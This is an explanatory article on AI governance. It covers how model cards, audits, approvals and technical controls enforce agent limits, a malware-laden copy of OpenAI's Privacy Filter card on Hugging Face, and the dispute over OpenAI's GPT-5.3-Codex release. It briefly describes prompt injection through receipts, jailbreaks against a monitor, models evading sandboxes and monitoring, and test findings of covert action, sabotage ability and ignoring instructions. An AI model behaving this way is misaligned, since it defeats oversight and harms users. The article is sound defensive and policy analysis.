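# Documentation, audits, approvals and technical controls in AI systems: who proves safety and who enforces the limits

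## What documents, audits, approvals and technical controls each do

Organisations handle the limits of an AI system through documentation, audits, approvals and technical controls. In a document, a developer states what the system does and cannot do. In an audit, a reviewer checks an organisation against a standard, law or policy. In an approval, a manager or committee authorises a release or use and accepts its risk. A technical control uses software or hardware to prevent an action, regardless of any document or approval.

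The distinction has become more important with AI agents, which are systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out with software tools, usually using a language model. A mistake in describing an agent can lead to a deleted database or missing money, whereas the same mistake about a chatbot would mislead someone.

Suppose a company gives its staff an expense assistant that reads photos of their receipts, compares them with the travel policy and files claims with the finance department. A software supplier built it on another firm's language model and wrote in its card (the document that describes the system, its tests and its limits) that the assistant cannot make payments. The finance director read the card and approved the launch. An outside auditor reviewed the company's AI policies, including one that requires a human to release every payment, and found them in order. To file claims,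 the assistant needs an access token for the company's accounting service. The supplier assumed that customers would issue a token for filing only. Nobody lied, but the company's administrator chose a ready-made role that covers both filing and paying claims, so the assistant can make payments.

### Between the model and the bank

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it outputs a request in a fixed format, such as a call to a function named "file claim" with an amount and an employee number. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out. Technical controls work on the path from the model's output to the action, or around it.

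A *tool permission*, the control closest to the model, determines which functions an agent may call and with which arguments. If the expense assistant had only one function for reading receipts and one for filing claims, it would have no way to request a payment. But the supplier gave it a general connector, which passes any request on to the accounting service. Even a permission list with one entry rules out very little if that tool is general enough. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an extreme case in which an agent's main tool is a computer with a browser, so the agent can do whatever a person could do there by scrolling, clicking and typing.

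A *runtime check* tests a particular action just before it takes effect, and can allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, shows how this differs from a permission. A programmer can approve in advance a command that fetches documentation from a website. If the agent later produces a similar command with an added instruction that writes a file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval, according to IMDA, even though the programmer has already allowed commands of that pattern.

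The request then goes to the outside service with a *credential*, which is a key, token or account role that identifies the requester. The credential's scope is the set of actions it allows. The service checks the scope itself, so a narrow scope still limits what can be done when every control on the company's side has failed, including when a fraudster hides instructions to the model in the text of a receipt, an attack known as prompt injection. The expense assistant's credential is too broad to provide this last protection.

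A *sandbox* is a computing environment separated from other systems and, if its builders choose, from the internet. An agent can run code in a sandbox without affecting anything outside it. The expense assistant could run in one too, but it needs a connection to the accounting service to do its job, and the connection it uses to submit claims can also carry payments.

A standing instruction telling a model never to pay anyone is more like a document than a technical control. The model usually follows it, but nothing stops the payment when it doesn't. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that keep an agent from calling a tool at all, and warns that safeguards in the prompt can fail or drop out of the model's attention. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a safeguard that uses a model may work best.

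Human sign-off is also hard to classify. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *technical controls* as safeguards that the information system itself carries out, mainly through hardware, software or firmware. When a person has to approve each payment, software holds the payment until that person releases it, so the control is only partly technical. NIST dropped the division into technical, operational and management controls from its main catalogue because it is not always clear where a control belongs. If a reviewer approves everything, the software still works as designed, but payments are no longer limited. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how quickly they respond.

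Unlike the expense assistant, a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has limits enforced by secure hardware. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues the agent a credential before each monthly run that sets which employee records it may open, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. The hardware checks every action against those terms, blocks any that fall outside them and logs the attempt. IMDA describes the design but reports no attempts to break it. Still, the director writes the limits directly into the credential that the hardware enforces, so they don't depend on a separate statement in a card that could turn out to be false.

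### What each of the four would reveal

Someone checking whether the expense assistant can make payments would probably start with the model card, which states what the supplier believed. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) treats a model card as a disclosure by its author, with no certifying force, and warns that it may contain little about tool permissions. A system card covers the assembled system, including its tools and safeguards, while an evaluation report records a particular test. These distinctions help explain how an honest supplier can write a false statement. The claim that the assistant cannot make payments is true of the language model alone, but it becomes false once a connector and a token are added, even though the model hasn't changed.

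The approval record would show who approved the launch, when, and on the basis of which documents. The word "authorization" can confuse matters because it has several meanings. NIST's *Security Authorization* entry includes a senior official's decision to let a system operate, a permission that a user or program holds, and the act of verifying a particular request. All three apply to the expense assistant: the director authorised the launch, the token carries authorisation to pay, and the accounting service will authorise any payment request that arrives with the token. If a colleague asks whether the assistant is authorised, a truthful "yes" can refer to any of the three.

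The director's reliance on the supplier's papers was not unusual either. NIST's definition of *authorization to use* lets an official approve a service based on another organisation's documents, provided the official explicitly accepts the risk. However, the director accepted the risk of a system that files claims, when the system supplied actually pays them.

A different audit would have caught the problem. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) says that assessors must determine whether controls are in place correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome, and that their work is not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". Assessors can look at specifications, which are documents such as policies and plans, and at mechanisms, which are the safeguards in hardware and software. They can examine, interview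 or test. The company's auditor examined specifications and correctly found that the company has a policy that a human must release every payment. If the auditor had tested the mechanism that same day, it would have failed.

The auditor in the example is a complete outsider, but any auditor who reads only policies will miss the token, whether independent or not. NIST lets customers define the depth and coverage of some assessments, so a pass means little unless the reader knows what the customer chose.

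Evidence about the technical control itself is easy to get in principle. The administrator can read the token's scope in the accounting service's settings, and a tester can try a forbidden action. For deployments of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends attempting disallowed actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold. If the tester types "please pay this claim" and the assistant declines, the refusal is evidence about the model's instructions but not about the token. A better test bypasses the model and uses the assistant's token to ask the accounting service directly for a one-cent payment to the company's own account. If the payment goes through, the card is false. If the service refuses, the log of that refusal is evidence of enforcement. The test has to use the live token, because a copy in a test environment may have a different role.

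A year of payment records with no payment under the assistant's token shows that the assistant has not paid anyone in that time, but it may still be able to.

### Stated, enforced, or both

Once the administrator replaces the token with one that only permits filing, the card states the limit accurately and the accounting service enforces it. But next year's administrator may issue a new token with the old role, and the limit would no longer be enforced, even though the card still stated it.

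Before the repair, the card stated the limit but nothing enforced it, which is arguably worse than not stating it, because people drop their own precautions when they read that something cannot happen. If the card had not mentioned payments, the finance director might have asked about them or set up an alert for every outgoing transfer.

A limit can also be enforced without being documented. Suppose the accounting service rejects any claim above 2,000 euros from an automated account, and no document mentions this. The limit makes the system safer than its documents suggest, but an employee whose claim for 2,300 euros is rejected cannot tell whether a rule or a fault caused the rejection. The employee may well split the claim in two or borrow a colleague's login, which has wider powers. An auditor cannot test a limit that nobody has disclosed, or give the company credit for it. If the company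 moves to another accounting service, the limit disappears, and no one has a reason to check for it because no document has become false. IMDA asks deployers to tell users at least what actions an agent can take, what data it can reach and what the users themselves are responsible for.

It can be reasonable to keep some limits confidential. People who know a fraud threshold, for example, can stay just below it. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* offers a sensible compromise for such cases, in which the public document states what kind of information is withheld, why, and who may review it. This allows an auditor to see the fraud threshold even if employees can't.

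### Who has to prove and who has to enforce

Even this small system involves several parties. The *developer* built the language model, and the supplier turned it into a product. The accounting service is the *tool provider*. The company is the *deployer*, which puts the system to use. An *evaluator* tests the model or the system, an *auditor* checks the organisation, and a *regulator* can require evidence or controls from any of them and penalise failure.

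Whoever must prove safety has to produce evidence for a claim, and whoever must enforce a limit has to keep it working. These are often different people. The supplier claimed that the assistant cannot make payments, so it should have evidence, but it never sees the customer's token. The administrator could narrow the token's scope in a minute, but nobody has asked the administrator to prove anything. An evaluator can show that a limit is missing but cannot add it. The accounting service enforces whatever scope the token has. If the only role it offers allows both filing and paying, the company cannot enforce the limit there and needs a runtime check or another service.

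Neumann and Singh (2026) describe this difficulty in general terms in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They argue that each actor in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only the components it manages, and that audits mostly examine the model in isolation or the finished application as a black box, overlooking the parts in between. Their argument is conceptual and relies on constructed examples, so it does not establish how often harm follows. Still, the token closely fits their description of an overlooked part, because it is outside the model and is not part of anything a user sees on the screen.

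IMDA holds deployers ultimately accountable for what their agents do. For the parts they cannot see, it advises them to ask suppliers for narrowly scoped keys and logs of tool calls and, if these are lacking, to find an alternative or give the agent less to do. This seems the right default, since the deployer is often the only party that can see both the card and the token. But it demands a lot of a small company that bought an assistant because it has no engineers.

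### Responsibility gaps

Suppose a forged receipt carries hidden instructions, and the assistant pays 4,000 euros to a stranger. The supplier wrote its sentence in good faith, the director relied on it, the auditor did what the contract required, and the administrator had never seen the card. Philosophers call such cases "responsibility gaps", which in the broad sense are harms that no party had both the duty and the means to prevent, or for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

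The term goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which used it more narrowly. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes control from manufacturer to operator because it specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

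The expense assistant's card serves the same purpose as Matthias's manual. By his rule, the supplier should be held responsible because the product did not behave as specified. That verdict is a little harsh on a supplier that had nothing to do with the token. It also shows that the case is not really one of his responsibility gaps. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that this particular receipt would mislead the model, but anyone could have read the token's scope.

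Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make room for such cases. Gaps also arise without any machine learning, they argue, in bureaucracies and companies where many people each contribute a little (the "problem of many hands"). They distinguish four kinds:

- In a culpability gap, nobody is open to legitimate blame, because everyone involved has a valid excuse.
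- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another why they and their system acted as they did, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a computer's diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap is the same failure towards citizens, when a public agency cannot account for its decisions.
- An active responsibility gap concerns the time before any harm: people do not know that preventing it is their job, or lack the ability or the motivation to do it.

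The administrator is in the last position. Choosing a role from a menu did not look like a safety decision.

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, sees an abundance of responsibility where others see none. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that a harm is either blameless or traceable to designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real failure is a "control gap", in which a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, since nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions for AI are.

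Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes to split responsibility gaps into difficulty in finding out who is to blame and misalignment of control. In the case of the expense assistant, an investigator with access to the accounting service's logs could find out fairly quickly who issued the token. But control was misaligned from the start, because the supplier who promised the limit could not enforce it, and the administrator who could had never heard of the promise.

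## A copied model card on Hugging Face

The expense assistant's supplier wrote a model card in good faith, but it turned out to be false. In May 2026, an attacker copied another company's genuine card and placed it beside malicious files.

This happened on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. It hosts more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Every model has a repository, which is a folder of files, and the model card is the README file in that folder. Hugging Face displays the card as the repository's front page. Whoever uploads the files also supplies the card.

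In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a second repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, containing a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card nearly word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF, and changed it only by adding an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

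The loader first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary script for loading a model. It then called a function named as if it verified a checksum, a routine test that a file has arrived undamaged. Instead, the function switched off a security check on the internet connection, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. A few steps later, another program collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without any message. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

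The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first and last name with three digits. HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads, but anyone who fakes likes would also have reason to fake downloads. The download total is probably more useful for explaining how the repository climbed the list than for estimating how many people it harmed. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that covered the case, noted that nobody knew how many users had run the files.

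HiddenLayer says it reported the repository to Hugging Face, whose security team confirmed that it violated the terms of service and removed it. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had commented publicly when MEXC wrote about the case. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, with a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. Their owner had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks before the first warning about the fake Privacy Filter.

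### What a model card is for

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They were concerned that developers released trained models with little information about where the models worked well and where they didn't. A face-analysis model, for example, can have a good average score and still do badly on darker-skinned women. Their remedy was a short document with nine sections:

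- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- intended use, including uses the developer advises against
- factors that may change performance, such as demographic groups or the type of camera
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the chosen factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card depends on the integrity of its writer. A card is meant to help an honest developer inform readers, and none of its nine sections lets readers confirm who the developer is.

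Honest developers often leave a lot out of their model cards. In 2024, Liang and colleagues surveyed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and a reader would need the last two to judge safety.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreeing 89.4 percent of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI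 and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Some of the gaps are in a card's most basic fields. The web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

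The average in 2024 was 58, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and scored a different group of companies. Some other changes are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 percent.

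The Index covers everything a company publishes, including its model cards, and gives higher scores for more disclosure. Disclosure is worth measuring, but measuring it would not help anyone recognise the fake Privacy Filter, because a copy of a complete card is as complete as the original.

### Why the card could be moved

A model card refers to its model by name, and anyone can put that name on a different model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that nothing on sites such as Hugging Face shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended to train. Visitors to the fake repository had one good clue, the account name in the address, which was "Open-OSS" instead of "openai".

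Even a correct account name is weak evidence. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can register an abandoned account name and recreate a model's old address. Software that fetches the model by name then receives the attacker's files. Visitors also depend on the website's security. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported an intrusion into the company's systems and recommended that users replace their access tokens.

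### Hashes and signatures

The first step towards tying a card to its files is to compute a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short string computed from the file's contents. If anyone changes a single character in the file, the string changes. A publisher can list the hashes of all the files in a release, including the card, in a *manifest*. A user who records the expected hashes in advance can have software reject any file that doesn't match, a practice called *pinning*.

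Pinning protects against later changes. In November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in a common file format (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). Two had a remote-control program hidden at the end of the file. On 26 November their uploader changed a template inside the file so that every reply from the model began with a command to unpack and run that program. Users who had pinned the earlier version would have rejected the update but kept a file with dormant malware in it, because a hash shows only that a file is unchanged.

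For the same reason, hashes alone would not have exposed the fake Privacy Filter. The attacker could have published correct hashes for the malicious files. Since the loader fetched its command from another website, the attacker could also replace the malware without changing the repository. Users need to get the right hashes from someone they have reason to trust.

A *digital signature* makes this possible. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that list. Managing keys for years is inconvenient, so Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and issues a short-lived certificate. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes this arrangement. AI models have had a common signing format since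 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, the company that later found the fake repository.

If OpenAI had signed the whole Privacy Filter release and the attacker had copied the signature along with the card, the check would have failed, because the altered card and the loader would not have matched OpenAI's manifest. But the attacker could have signed the fake release with their own account. That signature would have been valid, and it would have correctly identified Open-OSS as the publisher. A user therefore has to know whose signature to expect, and the checking tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected identity as an input.

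The signature also has to cover the card. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and rarely sign the entire release on open model sites. If the card isn't signed, anyone can rewrite it without invalidating the signature on the weights.

### Provenance records

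Many people run a *quantized* copy of a model instead of the files the original developer released. A third party has usually made this copy by rounding the model's numbers so that it fits on an ordinary computer. The third party can sign the copy, but the signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. A *provenance record* can help by listing the source weights, the software and its version, and the settings used to make the copy. If the record is complete, anyone can repeat the process and compare hashes.

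Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked how often this is possible for the 200 most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a usable model file. None disclosed enough for an outsider to repeat the process from the record. For 148 of them the original weights and other main inputs were available, but no publisher recorded the build environment, which includes the compiler that turned the quantization software's source code into a working program and the compiler's settings.

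The zero is less bad than it sounds, because the file format has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed more than most. After working out two settings that the cards omitted, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. Publishers could apparently make most such copies verifiable by writing down a little more. Sustained effort has made it possible for volunteers to rebuild over 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, with identical results.

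### Checks at download

A signature is evidence, and it becomes part of a technical control only when software checks it and refuses to load files that fail. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this step is mostly missing. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on company servers. When KServe fetches a model from Hugging Face or ordinary cloud storage, it accepts whatever the remote server sends. Some publishers sign their models, but users who want to check the signatures at download must set this up manually.

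The time verification takes is a weak reason to skip it. In Kliukovkin's measurements, computing the hash while the file downloads added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 percent. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a heavier burden, because some models exceed a terabyte and developers must sign again after every round of further training or compression. Both can be right, because a single check at download adds little time even if signing every intermediate version is a lot of work. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify hashes and signatures itself and refuse to start a model that fails, but the project had not adopted the design when the study appeared. Even with this design, someone with access to the running system could still alter the files after the check.

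### What a valid signature leaves open

If all these measures had been in place, a user could have confirmed that the card and the files came from OpenAI and had not changed since OpenAI signed them. The user still would not have known whether Privacy Filter catches as much personal information as OpenAI claims, because a card with a valid signature can still contain mistakes. Only tests of the model can support claims about how it behaves. The same applies to the longer system cards that companies use as evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

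A signature over the card still helps assign responsibility. It identifies who made the claim, and the publisher can't later replace the card and claim the new version was the original. With an unsigned card, an investigator first has to establish who wrote it and which files it described.

### Adoption by 2026

Model signing is furthest along where one company controls the catalogue. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC Catalog. OpenSSF reports work with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing seems the most promising approach, because authors don't have to learn anything new. Sigstore spread quickly in ordinary software, with 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its release in 2021. Large package registries such as PyPI and npm have adopted it.

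Signatures covering a whole release are still rare on open model sites, so a missing signature can't yet serve as a warning, because most honest releases lack one too. An optional check would also have done little for the victims of the fake Privacy Filter, since people who run a file because a model card tells them to are unlikely to verify it first. Hugging Face is better placed to act because it could check signatures at upload and show visitors who signed what. Users can also limit the damage by opening unfamiliar repositories in a sandbox that holds no passwords.

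Signing models will not stop every abuse of these sites, because an attacker who only needs a page with a link has no use for a convincing model. In December 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* on pages that steer visitors towards password-stealing software.

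## OpenAI's release approval for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published a fairly candid system card when it released its coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The dispute that followed was about a rule in another OpenAI document. Critics read the rule as requiring safeguards in case the model itself acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI read it as requiring them only for models that can work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, breaking the rule could lead to a fine.

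### The rule in the Preparedness Framework

The rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on AI capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks these capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two thresholds for each. A model with *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it without adequate safeguards. A model with *Critical* capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

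In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Four requirements then apply:

- security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the model
- safeguards against misuse, before outsiders get the model
- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale use inside OpenAI
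- contributions to policies and tools for cyberdefence

A *misaligned* model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The third requirement concerns internal use because OpenAI's staff run new models on the company's own systems, where a model good at hacking might get around the software that monitors it.

Before a release, the *Safety Advisory Group*, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews a Capabilities Report with test results. Where safeguards are necessary, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision, with or without the group's involvement, and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may ask outside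 experts for an opinion, but nobody outside the company has to approve a release.

### Why OpenAI classified the model as High

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It was also the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests. In one of them, the Cyber Range, an emulated network with 15 attack scenarios, it completed 12 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

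The label triggered safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran automated monitors over conversations and asked frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. It also withheld full access from developers who wanted to automate the model at scale, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking the monitor that evaluates conversations and found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that consistently get past it. OpenAI published this result and its reasons for launching anyway, chiefly that the monitor was only one of several safeguards.

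The system card covers misalignment much more briefly. OpenAI had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI said this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, although it suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. In a note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy".

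### Two readings of one table

The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the Preparedness Framework, in a table with separate columns for thresholds, risks and safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI describes models that could bypass its sandboxes and monitoring, and therefore undermine its control of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the safeguards column, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy.

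There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. Under the framework, the company works out how the risk in the table could arise, then chooses safeguards. If that risk requires both hacking skill and the ability to act alone for a long time, a model with only the hacking skill doesn't pose it, so the safeguard has nothing to prevent.

The rest of the document fits the critics' reading better. Where a safeguard depends on a condition, such as external deployment, OpenAI wrote the condition into the safeguards column, and it could have done the same with autonomy. In the long-range autonomy row of a second table, OpenAI requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that is High in any tracked area. GPT-5.3-Codex counted as High in two, cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI could answer that this row also applies only to models with long-range autonomy, but the row contains no such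 limit.

An appendix on misalignment is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims the company could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, with autonomy tests as the suggested evidence. That claim would be of very little use if a lack of autonomy already removed the need for safeguards.

On either reading, OpenAI could have released a model that really lacked autonomy. But on the critics' reading, it would have had to show in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy, or rely on another of the five claims, such as tight restrictions on what the model can access. On OpenAI's own reading, it could conclude that the model lacked autonomy and skip the report.

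### The Midas Project's allegation and OpenAI's reply

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that the High classification called for misalignment safeguards, which OpenAI did not appear to have implemented. The group also said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if the rule was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

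Others agreed about the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same conclusion.

The complaint about timing is hard to answer. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It therefore had more than two months to amend a sentence that it expected to apply soon.

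OpenAI rejected the allegation. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The spokesperson said this result came from proxy tests and had been confirmed by internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI maintained that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had used the system card to clarify the intended meaning. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

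This defence is more serious than the critics acknowledged. In a public document, OpenAI itself pointed out the ambiguity, and it had some evidence from its monitoring that the model was unlikely to misbehave. The Safety Advisory Group's agreement is weaker support, because the group works for OpenAI.

### Ruling out an ability without a test for it

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. In the system card, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and had to rely on *proxies*, which are tests of something related. Its example was TerminalBench, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks to complete on the command line.

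A low score on a proxy can rule out an ability if every model with that ability would score well. OpenAI used its hacking tests this way when it decided that earlier models were not High, because they had fallen short of the threshold on at least one test. It had no such threshold for autonomy. Without knowing what an autonomous model would score on TerminalBench, nobody can tell whether a given score is low enough to rule out autonomy.

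Short tests may also miss problems that only appear over days of work, when a model has many more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI later paused access to another model, trained for long tasks, after limited internal use led to new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). This shows how little a clean result on such tests can guarantee, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous.

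The other evidence in the system card is mixed. Irregular, a security lab that tested a nearly final version, reported that when the model stopped without solving a challenge, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions. The model also solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. These results support OpenAI. But testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making meaningful progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

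Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage and found that it rarely acted covertly. However, it had become better at sabotage, which Apollo said might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on a model's lack of capability. OpenAI relied largely on this kind of argument to justify going without the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as having High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy even though it could not reliably measure autonomy. OpenAI had not set a threshold for autonomy, so no test could have produced a warning comparable to the model passing every hacking threshold. The lack of such a warning would therefore be a weak defence of the difference in treatment.

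### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves to developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks. It also prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance. A catastrophic risk, as Nolan explains, is an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, which is far below the level of harm that the Preparedness Framework addresses. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher doubts that this will deter a company valued at $730 billion.

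Developers choose their own thresholds, the safeguards attached to them and how to test for them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the law's demands a low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's plan does not guarantee any particular protective practice. The clause that lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk supports their argument. A company legally required to follow such a plan still has the discretion the plan gives it.

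Developers also interpret their own frameworks, at least until a regulator or court steps in. Gallagher gives another example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test, saying the threshold did not apply to coding models. The company could still argue about which models the rule covered, even though the threshold was precise.

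Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't want to leave the job to the companies either. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator supervises it. In February, a similar board could have decided what OpenAI's table meant before the model shipped.

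### A second framework for legal purposes

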